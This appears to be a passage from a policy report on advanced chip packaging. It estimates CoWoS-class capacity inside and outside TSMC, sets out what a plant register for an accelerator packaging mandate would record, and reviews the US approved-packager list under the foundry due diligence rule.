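| Tongfu, Nantong, China | Nantong Huada Microelectronics | China, Malaysia | AMD |
| Powertech, Hsinchu County, Taiwan | No controlling shareholder | Taiwan, Japan | Mostly memory makers |
| Huatian, Tianshui, China | Tianshui Huatian Electronics Group | China, Malaysia | Mostly Chinese chip designers |

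ASE's holding company owns two large packagers, ASE and its former rival SPIL, which is based in Taichung. The two combined in 2018 and still run their own plants. DIGITIMES's *Marvell、NVIDIA訂單在握 封測大廠日月光、京元電迎結構性成長* (2026) links the growth of ASE and KYEC to orders from Nvidia and Marvell, which designs custom AI chips for cloud companies.

Much of this work comes through TSMC. Zeng attributes ASE's growth mainly to TSMC's shortage of CoWoS capacity, which has led TSMC to outsource more on-substrate work and wafer testing. Zeng expects final testing and full-process packaging to follow. Under a mandate, an ASE plant that does the full process would take on the duties of attestation and refusal that otherwise fall on TSMC.

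ASE is also adding plants quickly. DoNews reports 15 projects at ASE and SPIL in 2026, of which 13 are new developments and two are purchases of existing sites. DIGITIMES's *Taiwan, US, and China OSAT strategies diverge* (2026) describes similar purchases in Taiwan and Malaysia. Buying a building is faster than constructing one, so a plant could start operating between annual updates of the register.

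Amkor is headquartered in Arizona but has done its packaging abroad, with its most advanced work in South Korea. It broke ground on an Arizona campus in 2025. *TSMC-Amkor alliance jolts packaging map as ASE races to expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor in 2026 to expand advanced packaging in the state. TSMC already makes logic dies in Arizona, so the agreement should let more accelerators go from wafer to finished package without leaving the United States. Amkor would own the plant even where it used TSMC's packaging method, so the register should make Amkor responsible for what happens there.

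Powertech has mostly packaged memory. TrendForce described its advanced packaging business as still in transition in 2024, but the company plans to spend NT$50 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, according to 金融界. A regulator should list companies like Powertech before they become major accelerator packagers, because enrolling a plant is cheaper while it is still fitting out its production line than once customers depend on it.

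Wang (2026), in *Taiwan OSATs expand non-China capacity with US and SEA push*, reports that the smaller Taiwanese companies KYEC, Greatek and Tong Hsing are expanding outside Taiwan and China, as are ASE and SPIL. The regulator will therefore have to deal with more host governments even if the number of companies stays the same.

### When a plant's owner and location differ

Tongfu owes much of its processor business to two plants that used to belong to AMD. In 2016 it bought 85 percent of AMD's packaging operations in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, and AMD kept the rest. AMD is still the key customer, and ICTbusiness attributes Tongfu's 29 percent revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AMD's growing AI packaging orders. Malaysia regulates the Penang plant, but its parent company is Chinese, and AMD, its minority owner and customer, is American.

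JCET became an international company in a similar way, by buying STATS ChipPAC, a Singapore company with plants there and in South Korea, in 2015. JCET now counts eight manufacturing facilities across China, Singapore and South Korea. Huatian controls Unisem, a Malaysian packager with plants in Ipoh and Chengdu. A register would class the Chengdu plant as Malaysian if it went by Unisem's headquarters, or the Ipoh plant as Chinese if it went by the parent company.

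WiseRoad is a Beijing investment firm, so its position in the ranking comes from companies it bought, including UTAC, a packager based in Singapore. In 2021 it also agreed to buy four plants in mainland China from ASE. LaPedus cites a press report that WiseRoad was considering selling UTAC. A sale could give several plants an owner in another country without changing their production lines.

Plants in China have also passed from foreign to Chinese owners. In 2024, JCET bought 80 percent of SDSS, a Shanghai plant that belonged to the American memory company Western Digital, and KYEC sold its Suzhou subsidiary KLTech. TrendForce attributes a 14.5 percent fall in KYEC's revenue mainly to that sale. Some foreign companies still package chips in China, including Amkor in Shanghai, SPIL in Suzhou and Intel in Chengdu.

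For a mandate, a plant's location usually matters more than its parent company's headquarters. If China stayed out of the scheme, Malaysia could still inspect the Penang plant of Tongfu, a Chinese company, and close it for breaking the rules. The United States could order Amkor, an American company, to enroll its Shanghai plant, but China could forbid the plant to hand over its records or let foreign inspectors in.

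Ownership still matters because a parent company can move equipment, engineers and orders between its plants. If Malaysia joined the scheme and China did not, Tongfu's Penang plant could follow every rule while the company sent a difficult customer to its Suzhou plant. The regulator could require enrolled plants to report orders they pass to an affiliate, as they do orders they refuse. A stricter rule would let a company enroll only if all its capable plants enrolled, but then the Chinese government's decision about Suzhou could exclude Penang. The rule would also exclude Amkor if its Shanghai plant could do the work and China kept that plant from complying.

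### What the register should record

The register should have one entry for each plant, listing at least its legal owner, site, process step, monthly capacity and customer. SEMI's *Worldwide Assembly & Test Facility Database, 2026 Edition* (2026) would supply a first draft for up to $11,000. It lists each plant's ownership, address, packaging abilities and interposer types, but its published list of fields does not include monthly capacity or customers. SEMI and its partner TechSearch also rely on public sources and what companies tell them, whereas a regulator could punish a company for a false answer.

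The regulator needs to identify the company that holds each plant's permits and whoever ultimately controls that company. China Resources controls JCET with less than a quarter of the shares, so a majority-ownership test would miss it. The register should therefore record who appoints most of the board as well as who owns the stock. Companies should report a planned sale before it closes, so that the duties attached to a plant pass to the buyer.

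The entry should identify the site by street address, and preferably by building. ASE has many buildings in Kaohsiung, and an inspector with permission to enter one may find that the accelerator line is in another. The entry should also name the government with authority to inspect the site.

The process-step field distinguishes accelerator packagers from other packagers. "Advanced packaging" is too vague an entry, because companies use the term for everything from phone processors to accelerators. Each plant should report whether it can join logic dies to HBM, mount assemblies on substrates or run final tests, and list the machines it uses for each step. Machine lists are easier to verify than descriptions, since an inspector can count the bonders and compare them with the equipment maker's sales records. The regulator should keep a plant on the list if it has the machines, even if it says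 it doesn't package accelerators.

Companies rarely publish monthly capacity. When JCET announced its $1.2 billion expansion in June 2026, it did not disclose the plant's product mix or planned output, Yicai reports. The regulator should ask for monthly capacity at each process step, measured in interposer wafers for the joining step and in finished units for the later ones. It also needs to know the interposer size, because a wafer yields fewer large interposers than small ones. These figures go out of date quickly. Newtalk reports that KYEC planned to spend $1.57 billion on expansion in 2026, more than its 2025 revenue. Quarterly updates would be more useful than SEMI's annual ones, and companies should have to notify the regulator before starting a new bonding line.

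"Customer" can mean several companies at once. When ASE mounts an Nvidia accelerator on its substrate, the order may come from TSMC, the design from Nvidia and the money from a cloud company. The register should list both the company that placed the order and the company that designed the logic die. If it listed only the first, a large part of ASE's accelerator work might appear under TSMC, and nobody could match that work with the foundry's record of whose dies it made.

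Customer names and capacity are also the most commercially sensitive fields, for the same reason that the registry's package counts are sensitive. The regulator could keep these two fields confidential and publish the owner, site and process step, so that foundries and HBM makers can check that the plants they send parts to are enrolled.

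## Measuring CoWoS-class capacity outside TSMC

Packagers outside TSMC and China will probably have about 50,000 wafers per month of CoWoS-class capacity at the end of 2026, against about 130,000 at TSMC. That is a little over a quarter of the combined total, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to a third, and no company has published the numbers needed to settle it. Both capacity figures are in interposer wafers, each of which yields several finished packages.

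### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Two estimates cover both TSMC and its competitors. The first, from December 2025, is DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, which relies on equipment suppliers. They expected 127,000 wafers per month at TSMC by the end of 2026 and 40,000 at other companies, including ASE, Amkor and UMC:

40,000 ÷ (127,000 + 40,000) ≈ 24 percent

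The second estimate is from June 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports an estimate from Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, of 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC and 50,000 to 60,000 for its OSAT partners. These ranges put the outside share between 26 percent (the OSATs' low figure with TSMC's high one) and 33 percent (the OSATs' high figure with TSMC's low one).

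TrendForce calls the OSATs' 50,000 to 60,000 wafers "new capacity", which could mean everything they will have or only what they are adding. The first is more likely, because the article says the whole industry could approach 200,000 wafers per month. That is the sum of 140,000 and 60,000, which leaves no room for lines the OSATs already had. If the figure covers only additions, their existing capacity must be counted too. In 2024, DIGITIMES forecast that ASE and Amkor would together have 17,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025. Adding those would raise the outside share to between 32 and 39 percent.

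The two estimates also count different companies. The June figure covers only OSATs, while the December figure includes UMC and so may count the same interposer wafer twice, once at UMC and again at the plant that bonds dies to it. The apparent growth from 40,000 to 50,000 or more could therefore overstate or understate the real change.

Newer reports update only TSMC's capacity. In August, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) put it at 130,000 to 140,000 by the end of the year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a September summary of a Taiwanese news report, put it at 130,000.

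| Estimate | TSMC, wafers per month | Outside TSMC | Outside share | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, 2024 | Over 65,000 | 17,000 | About 21% | Forecast for end of 2025, ASE and Amkor only |
| DIGITIMES, December 2025 | 127,000 | 40,000 | 24% | Suppliers' forecast for end of 2026 |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 50,000–60,000 | 26–33% | Forecast for 2026, outside figure possibly additions only |
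| TrendForce, August 2026 | 130,000–140,000 | Not given | – | Forecast for end of 2026 |
| AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | 130,000 | Not given | – | Forecast for end of 2026 |

Figures for individual companies suggest that 40,000 is a little low. On December 8, 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025) cited equipment sources who expected ASE to reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers per month by "year-end", more than triple its output at the time. Given the date, they almost certainly meant the end of 2026. A November 2026 headline, DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026), puts ASE and SPIL ahead of Amkor in capacity for the first time in 2027. If Amkor is still ahead at the end of 2026, ASE and Amkor together have at least 40,000 to 50,000 wafers per month, not counting UMC or Powertech.

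All the figures for the end of 2026 are forecasts of installed capacity, meaning what the machines could process if they all ran. For comparison, TrendForce put TSMC's capacity in December 2025 at 75,000 to 80,000. Machines may produce little for months after they are installed. ASE said in April that its full-process lines needed large sets of paired machines, that it was still tuning and qualifying them, and that it expected output to rise mainly in the fourth quarter (MarketBeat, 2026).

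A year-end rate also overstates the year's production. If TSMC grew steadily from 70,000 wafers per month to 135,000 during 2026, it would process about 1.23 million wafers, while twelve months at the year-end rate would be 1.62 million. A regulator estimating how many accelerators already exist should use the total processed over the year. The year-end rate is better for judging the number that packagers could make next year.

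### Why work moved out of TSMC

According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), CoWoS has been in short supply since 2023, and Nvidia, the largest customer, reserved much of it early. TrendForce cites a report that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 of TSMC's CoWoS wafers for 2026. If TSMC processes about 1.23 million that year, roughly 400,000 remain for all other customers, including Google, AMD, Amazon and Broadcom.

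The shortage may be easing. The June report forecast that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20 percent to 10 percent by the end of the year. But Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reported that in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, still called capacity "extremely tight".

Even after the shortage ends, customers will have a reason to use packagers other than TSMC. TrendForce reports that leading chip designers do not want to depend on one supplier and are developing a second supply chain, with ASE as the main beneficiary. A designer that has spent a year qualifying ASE's line is unlikely to abandon it as soon as TSMC has spare capacity.

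TSMC outsourced CoWoS work in stages, starting with what was easiest to hand over. Ho and Ke report in *TSMC outsources part of CoWoS packaging production to OSATs* that by November 2021 it had outsourced part of the process to ASE, SPIL and Amkor, particularly for low-volume custom products. For years the OSATs mostly did the on-substrate step, under technology licenses from TSMC. TrendForce reports that when TSMC first outsourced chip-on-wafer orders, it chose SPIL's plant in central Taiwan and excluded Chinese companies. At the time, SPIL could process only 40,000 to 50,000 CoWoS wafers a year, or about 4,000 a month.

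TSMC outsourced little chip-on-wafer work until 2026. In August, TrendForce, citing the South Korean newspaper ETNews, reported that TSMC had decided to expand this work significantly at ASE and other OSATs. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Outsourcing, Boosting Orders for Korean Post-Processing Equipment Makers*, from Asia Business Daily, reported that TSMC had begun outsourcing a significant portion of its core packaging processes. The OSATs were still discussing buying dicing and bonding machines at the time. Lead times for TSMC's own packaging equipment were at least seven to nine months in July, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. If the OSATs face similar waits, most of this expansion will arrive in 2027 and should not count toward the 2026 total.

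When TSMC bonds the dies and ASE mounts the result on a substrate, the wafer is already counted in TSMC's capacity. Adding ASE's on-substrate capacity would count it twice and make ASE look like an alternative to TSMC when it only finishes TSMC's parts. Published estimates are rarely labeled as bonding or on-substrate capacity, so some of the 50,000 to 60,000 wafers may be on-substrate capacity.

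#### ASE and SPIL's own lines

ASE and SPIL are also building chip-on-wafer lines that do not depend on TSMC's overflow. Mirror Daily, a Taiwanese newspaper that TrendForce cites, reported in June that customers such as AMD were backing these lines. TSMC would still make the logic wafers but would ship them directly to ASE or SPIL for the whole CoWoS process. TSMC would then know how many dies it sent but not how many accelerators they became. Under a packaging mandate, that number would have to come from ASE or SPIL.

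DIGITIMES reported that several customers were also considering ASE's FOCoS, with progress possible from the second half of 2026. In July, ASE raised its planned 2026 capital spending to $10.5 billion, according to TrendForce's *ASE Again Raises 2026 CapEx to Record US$10.5B* (2026). ASE expects revenue from its most advanced packaging and testing to double to at least $7.5 billion in 2027.

TSMC is also growing quickly, so this spending may not change the outside share much. Chen reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers per month at TSMC in 2027, and AsiaAI.FYI gives a target of 260,000 by 2028. If the OSATs doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while TSMC reached 200,000, the outside share would be one third.

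### Amkor's ten-year agreement with TSMC

Amkor's best-known expansion, in Arizona, adds nothing to the 2026 figures. In June, Amkor (2026) and TSMC announced a ten-year agreement for TSMC to buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor there. It follows an October 2024 memorandum of understanding in which TSMC (2024) planned to contract "turnkey" services, meaning Amkor would do the whole job. Neither company has said how many wafers the agreement covers.

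TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) gives 2028 as the start of production at Amkor's Arizona campus and 2029 as the target for TSMC's first advanced packaging plant in the state. Until then, many of the chips that TSMC makes in Arizona have to go to Asia for packaging. The dates could slip, and Amkor says in its announcement that it cannot guarantee the campus will open on schedule or at all.

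Nvidia is also paying for capacity there. In July, Amkor (2026) announced a $1.5 billion multi-year agreement that includes a prepayment from Nvidia toward Amkor's expansion in the United States. The two deals could cover some of the same machines, so a forecaster should not add them together. For now, Amkor's share of the outside capacity is in its Asian plants, and a mandate that took effect in 2027 would need the cooperation of the governments that host them.

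### Bridge packaging at AMD and Intel

The usual unit of capacity assumes a full-size interposer, which some packaging methods do not use. AMD's Elevated Fanout Bridge (EFB) connects neighboring dies with a small silicon bridge above an ordinary package substrate. Borecraft's *AMD scales bridge packaging to route around TSMC’s CoWoS bottleneck* (2026) explains that OSATs can assemble it using existing substrate types and packaging lines. That makes EFB easier to expand than a process built around TSMC's interposers.

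In May 2026, AMD announced more than $10 billion of investment in Taiwan, including work with ASE and SPIL on a wafer-based version of EFB (AMD, 2026). Powertech has qualified a version made on rectangular panels. AMD ties this work to its "Venice" server processors, not to accelerators. But Borecraft notes that AMD used EFB in 2021 for the MI250X, an accelerator with HBM. A regulator should therefore treat an EFB line as capable of making accelerators even if it currently makes only processors.

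AsiaAI.FYI reports that Intel is promoting EMIB-T, the newer version of its bridge method, for custom AI chips from customers such as Google and Amazon. Neither of the two main estimates lists Intel among the outside packagers, and EMIB has no interposer wafers to count, so the outside share of a quarter to a third probably excludes Intel. That share will become a less accurate guide if EMIB-T reaches high volume in 2027 as planned. EMIB might also spread to other packagers. When asked about it on ASE's July earnings call, managers said they would add it to the company's plans if customers wanted it, according to StatementDog's transcript, *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

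Panels create a similar unit problem. Han (2026) reports in *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* that Powertech plans mass production on panels by mid-2027 and that customers have already booked most of the capacity. ASE plans to start its own line, with panels 310 millimeters on each side, in the first quarter of 2027. Each ASE panel has an area of 96,100 square millimeters, about 1.36 times that of a standard 300-millimeter wafer, and wastes less space at the edges. A capacity register that recorded 1,000 of these panels as 1,000 wafers would undercount the line's capacity by at least a quarter. Finished packages per month is a better unit for both bridges and panels.

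### Accelerators and server processors

Much of the outside capacity is not used for accelerators. DIGITIMES reported in November that TSMC's CoWoS lines were full and that TSMC was prioritizing accelerator customers. As a result, orders for server processors, the general-purpose chips that run most data center software, have been moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. These processors usually have no HBM, so a mandate limited to packages that combine advanced logic with HBM would not cover them.

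News about ASE suggests that it packages a mixture of accelerators and other processors. SETN's *LEAP放量吞CPU大單 ！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元* (2026) reported large CPU orders in November. A month earlier, SETN's *CoWoS+TPU爆發！「這封測大廠」吃下台積電外溢訂單 目標價上看800元* (2026) credited part of ASE's growth to Google's TPUs, which are accelerators, although those orders could include testing and on-substrate work. ASE has said that its full-process lines serve graphics processors, server processors and custom chips, but it has not given the proportions.

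Suppose that half of a 50,000-wafer outside capacity goes to server processors and that TSMC's 130,000 all goes to accelerators. The outside share of accelerator packaging would then be:

25,000 ÷ (130,000 + 25,000) ≈ 16 percent

The one-half share is only a guess. A regulator estimating how many accelerators a TSMC-only mandate would miss in normal business should use something like this lower share. The full capacity matters more when a customer is trying to avoid the mandate, since an OSAT could move a line from processors to accelerators. The switch would require a supply of HBM, and it would take time because the plant has to qualify the new product.

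### From wafers to packages

The first step in converting wafers into accelerators is to divide the wafer's area by the interposer's. A 300-millimeter wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, and the largest silicon interposer that TSMC offers is about 2,700 square millimeters, which gives 26 interposers per wafer.

The real number is lower because the wafer is round. A square interposer of that size is about 52 millimeters on each side. Four rows of four make a block 208 millimeters across, with a diagonal of about 294 millimeters, which barely fits on the wafer. The strips left around the block are too narrow for another interposer. The wafer therefore yields 16 interposers, and more than a third of its area goes unused.

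For a line that processes 1,000 wafers per month:

1,000 wafers × 16 packages × 12 months = 192,000 packages a year

Some packages fail. If 95 percent survived bonding and the later steps, about 182,000 would remain.

A packaging line with little more than half a percent of the combined capacity of TSMC and the outside packagers could finish enough accelerators for more than 20,000 eight-accelerator servers a year. A company of that size would barely show up in a market share table, but it would still need logic dies and HBM. If each package took eight HBM stacks, the line would use well over a million stacks a year, and other suppliers might notice that demand.

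The same calculation for 50,000 wafers per month gives 9.6 million packages a year before yield loss. This is an upper limit on accelerator production, since the lines also make processors and do not all run at full capacity.

Interposer size affects the number of finished accelerators more than yield does. Only six square interposers with twice the area would fit on a wafer, although slightly more could fit if they were rectangular. Accelerators are getting larger as designers add more logic and memory, so a packager can double its wafer capacity and still finish fewer accelerators, though each is more powerful. Neither the designers nor TSMC disclose packages per wafer or packaging yields, so Epoch AI has to estimate both separately for each chip when it converts wafers to accelerators.

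### Why the figures come from analysts and suppliers

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but it sometimes gives growth rates. TrendForce reports that in May TSMC forecast CoWoS capacity growth of more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, which compounds to about a 19-fold increase. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers per month in 2027, it would have been at most about 10,600 in 2022. Epoch AI uses 13,000 to 16,000 for the end of 2023, so the analysts' figures are roughly consistent with TSMC's forecast.

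ASE discloses more about its finances than about its wafer capacity. On the July call, it reported that its packaging and testing lines were 80 to 85 percent utilized and that 70 percent of its equipment spending would go to leading-edge work. But the utilization figure also covers ordinary packaging, and ASE's advanced revenue combines packaging with testing. Converting either number into wafers per month requires guessing at prices.

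Packagers have good reasons not to disclose their capacity, since the figure would help competitors and give customers an advantage in price negotiations. Analysts therefore ask equipment suppliers, who know how many bonders each packager has ordered. Suppliers can be wrong about when a machine will start running or which product it will be used for, and they benefit when investors expect more orders. In July, according to Chen, suppliers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its next round of orders, so their forecasts for 2027 were partly guesses about their own sales.

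The estimates are also less independent than they look. Newspapers, brokers and research firms repeat one another's numbers, and several reports that agree on 130,000 may come from the same few suppliers. In March, Zeng (2026) put TSMC's target at 125,000, close to the suppliers' December figure of 127,000, but this is weak confirmation if both figures came from the same supply chain.

Past forecasts have been far off. In June 2025, DIGITIMES expected TSMC to have capacity for only 88,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026 and considered a shortage relatively unlikely. Six months later, the suppliers' figure was 44 percent higher.

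The share of capacity outside TSMC has changed less than the totals. The June 2025 forecast put worldwide capacity for 2026 at 1.313 million wafers. If TSMC had grown steadily to 88,000 wafers a month from the roughly 70,000 that the forecast implies for the end of 2025, it would have accounted for about 950,000 of the year's total, leaving about 28 percent for everyone else, including Chinese packagers. A regulator can therefore trust an outside share of "a quarter to a third" more than any specific number of wafers. But the June 2026 range for OSATs alone is 10,000 wafers a month wide, equal to 1.9 million large packages a year, so a regulator could not use estimates like these to detect that a line producing 1,000 wafers a month was missing from the register.

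## The US list of approved packagers as a working model

The US government already keeps a list of approved chip packagers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put 24 companies on it in January 2025, as part of an export-control rule often called the foundry due diligence rule. If a listed packager signs a statement about the number of transistors in a finished package, the foundry that made the dies can rely on that statement instead of applying for an export license. This is the closest existing case of a government enrolling packagers, although being on the list involves far less than a packaging mandate would.

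The list matters well beyond the United States. Foundries need American tools or software to make advanced chips, and US export law covers many of the resulting chips, even when a Taiwanese foundry ships them to a packager in Malaysia.

### Why checks at the foundry were not enough

Before 2025, foundries relied mainly on customers' statements about a chip's performance and on the 50-billion-transistor warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) found that some chips below that count are powerful enough to need a license. A foundry that does not control the packaging also cannot know which finished chip its die will go into.

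The bureau had seen Chinese buyers use shell companies and intermediaries, and the rule came a few months after TSMC dies turned up in accelerators from the Chinese company Huawei. The bureau therefore based the new checks on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry and packager can work out between them. Neither fact depends on the customer's honesty. The test is crude because neither fact measures performance, and a laptop processor can have more transistors than a small accelerator. But it is much harder to cheat than a test that relies on a datasheet from an unknown customer.

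### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

The rule covers logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. A foundry or OSAT exporting such a chip must presume that the chip is a data center accelerator in the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. The presumption also applies when the company transfers the chip to someone else within the same country, but it does not apply to companies further down the chain, such as distributors.

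A chip belongs in this category if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800. That figure is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip achieves it in a small area of silicon. In a February 2025 correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that chips caught by the presumption needed a license for every destination.

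Someone the bureau trusts has to vouch for the chip to overcome the presumption:

| Who vouches | Condition | What they attest |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's designer | The bureau has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorized" | Performance is below the controlled level |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo | The package is below the transistor limit |
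| An OSAT | It packages the chip and is on the approved list | The package is below the transistor limit |

The bureau began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Alphabet. Other designers could temporarily count as "authorized" if they were based in Taiwan or in a country that the bureau considers a reliable partner, and had no parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves, which it passed on to the bureau.

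Real accelerators are still controlled. If Nvidia designs a chip above the performance limit, its datasheet shows that the chip is controlled, and the usual license rules apply. The packager's statement is useful mainly for smaller chips from designers that the bureau has not vetted. The approved list therefore helps the government set aside chips that are probably not accelerators, but it does not restrict who may package accelerators.

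### Counting transistors across the whole package

A package that contains HBM must have fewer than 30 billion transistors for the foundry's or packager's statement to work. The limit for packages without HBM rises over time.

| Year in which the export is completed | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
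| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. Read literally, the limit for packages without HBM would fall back to 30 billion for a year and then jump to 40 billion, though the bureau probably meant 35 billion to continue. In its February correction, the bureau reprinted the passage with the gap still in it. It also kept a paragraph under which companies are to presume that packages *below* the limits are controlled, the reverse of its own explanation of the rule. The intention is clear enough, but a packager that has to sign a legal statement would reasonably want the text fixed.

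The packager adds up the density-times-area estimate over all the advanced logic dies in the package:

estimated transistors = sum over dies of (transistor density of the process × die area)

Dies made on older processes add nothing to the total, and neither does the memory. Suppose that a customer orders dies of 160 square millimeters on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimeter:

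100 million × 160 = 16 billion transistors per die

A package with one of these dies has well under 30 billion transistors. But if a packager puts two of them side by side with HBM, the total is 32 billion, and no foundry or packager can use the count to overcome the presumption. The foundry makes the same dies in both cases. The bureau needed packagers because only someone who knows the design of the final package can tell which case applies.

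The same two dies without HBM would fail in 2026 and pass in 2027.

Because the estimate tends to run high, a count from the chip's layout file might lower the figure from 32 billion to 28 billion and clear the package. But designers guard that file closely, so the foundry may have to do the count.

### Which companies are on the list

The bureau looked for companies that were already working on advanced logic chips and had headquarters outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and then vetted them one by one. It did not sort them into types, but a rough grouping by main business shows how mixed they are:

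| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Foundries and chipmakers that also package | TSMC, UMC, GlobalFoundries, Samsung, Intel, IBM |
| Large OSATs | ASE, Amkor, Powertech |
| Mostly testing | Ardentec, Doosan Tesna, Giga Solution, KESM, Micro Silicon Electronics, Sigurd |
| Memory, display-chip and wafer-level packaging | HT Micron, LB Semicon, Nepes, Raytek, SFA Semicon, Steco |
| Substrates, optical parts and small-batch packaging | Shinko Electric, Fabrinet, QP Technologies |

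Few of these companies could join a large logic die to HBM. The list still serves its purpose, because the bureau wanted companies it could trust to vouch for ordinary chips. But a regulator who treated all 24 as accelerator packagers would badly overestimate how many there are.

The list also leaves out seven of the ten largest OSATs by 2024 revenue. JCET, Tongfu, Huatian and WiseRoad are Chinese, which bars them from applying. KYEC, ChipMOS and Hana Micron have headquarters in Taiwan or South Korea, so that bar does not explain their absence. KYEC's absence is the most surprising, because it does so much AI chip testing. It can still test Nvidia's accelerators, because Nvidia vouches for its own chips.

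### How a packager gets on the list

An OSAT applies by email, in the form of a request for an advisory opinion. It has to provide:

- its identity and the address of every site
- its ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military
- the advanced logic chips that it expects to handle, with their performance and known end uses
- a description of its record-keeping
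- a signed promise to follow the rules and to allow US officials to inspect its sites.

The End-User Review Committee, made up of several US agencies, decides which packagers to approve. It may consider the applicant's compliance with US export controls, what its products have been used for, its relationships with US and foreign companies, and its ability to prevent diversion. It also looks at the home country's export controls and support for international control agreements. The committee can also ask for an inspection before approving an applicant.

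The committee will not consider any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The bureau reasons that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. This rule would exclude UTAC in Singapore for as long as WiseRoad owned it, even if every UTAC plant had a perfect record.

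Membership of Country Group D:5 can change for reasons unrelated to chips. Cambodia left the group in February 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A packager based there became eligible to apply without changing anything.

A listed company must promptly report any important change to the information it gave the committee, and it must file a new request if control of the company changes hands. The bureau can suspend the company or remove it from the list. These terms would suit a packaging mandate well, especially because packaging plants often change owners. Applicants already provide most of the information a regulator would want in a plant register, except for monthly capacity and the machines at each site.

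### Trusted witnesses without security duties

The rule requires an approved packager to give an honest transistor count and to state correctly whether the package contains HBM. It imposes none of the other duties that a packaging mandate could include, such as registering packages or fitting a security component.

Packagers face no penalty for being off the list. The bureau states that a rejected applicant can still receive export licenses, can apply again and faces no new license requirement. A mandate that let only enrolled packagers handle covered chips would need a much stronger legal basis, because a company that failed the vetting would lose its accelerator business. The committee would presumably have to explain rejections and allow appeals.

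Every quarter, foundries must tell the bureau which controlled or presumed-controlled chips they sold to each authorized designer, and how many. They also fill in a questionnaire about signs of a shell company, such as a customer with no website, an order too large for the customer's size or a freight company named as the final destination. The bureau gave foundries the regular reporting duty because only a few can make these chips, and those few deal with many designers and packagers.

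Outside records like those quarterly numbers would help a regulator check a packaging plant's books. But foundries do not have to report sales to approved designers. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom are all approved, so the reports leave out most of the world's accelerators. A packaging mandate could use the same form without exempting sales to approved designers.

The bureau expected the new requests and reports to add 1,704 submissions and 385 hours of work, or less than 14 minutes per submission. That may be realistic for a routine form but not for a company's first description of its ownership, products and record-keeping.

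A false statement could be expensive, in principle. Miller & Chevalier report that the American equipment maker Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports, twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed. The case did not involve transistor counts, but it shows that a signature under US export law can carry risk. Catching a false count would depend on how often inspectors visit. The bureau received $44 million more for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement team.

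### What the industry objected to

In its March 2025 comments to the bureau, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) accepted the need for export controls but asked for several changes to the rule. Some of its points would apply equally to a packaging mandate.

The most important one concerns timing. When the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the dies. The packager has not yet built the package at that point, so it can only attest to a plan. The association wanted to exempt foundries from obtaining the attestation when they ship to an approved OSAT. That would solve the practical problem, but the foundry would send out dies with no commitment about how they would be packaged. A better fix might be to require two attestations, one about the planned package before the dies leave the foundry and another about the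 finished part before it leaves the packaging plant. A regulator could then compare the two.

The association also made a good argument that companies that only test chips should not be able to attest, because only the company that packages a chip can verify the count. Under the bureau's text, companies that only test can apply for the list, and several of the 24 do mostly testing.

The rule does not specify whether approval covers subsidiaries. ASE Technology Holding is on the list, but its subsidiary SPIL is not listed separately. The association asked the bureau to treat all subsidiaries of approved OSATs as approved. Failing that, the association wanted the bureau to accept a parent company's attestation as sufficient for a plant in an arms-embargoed country.

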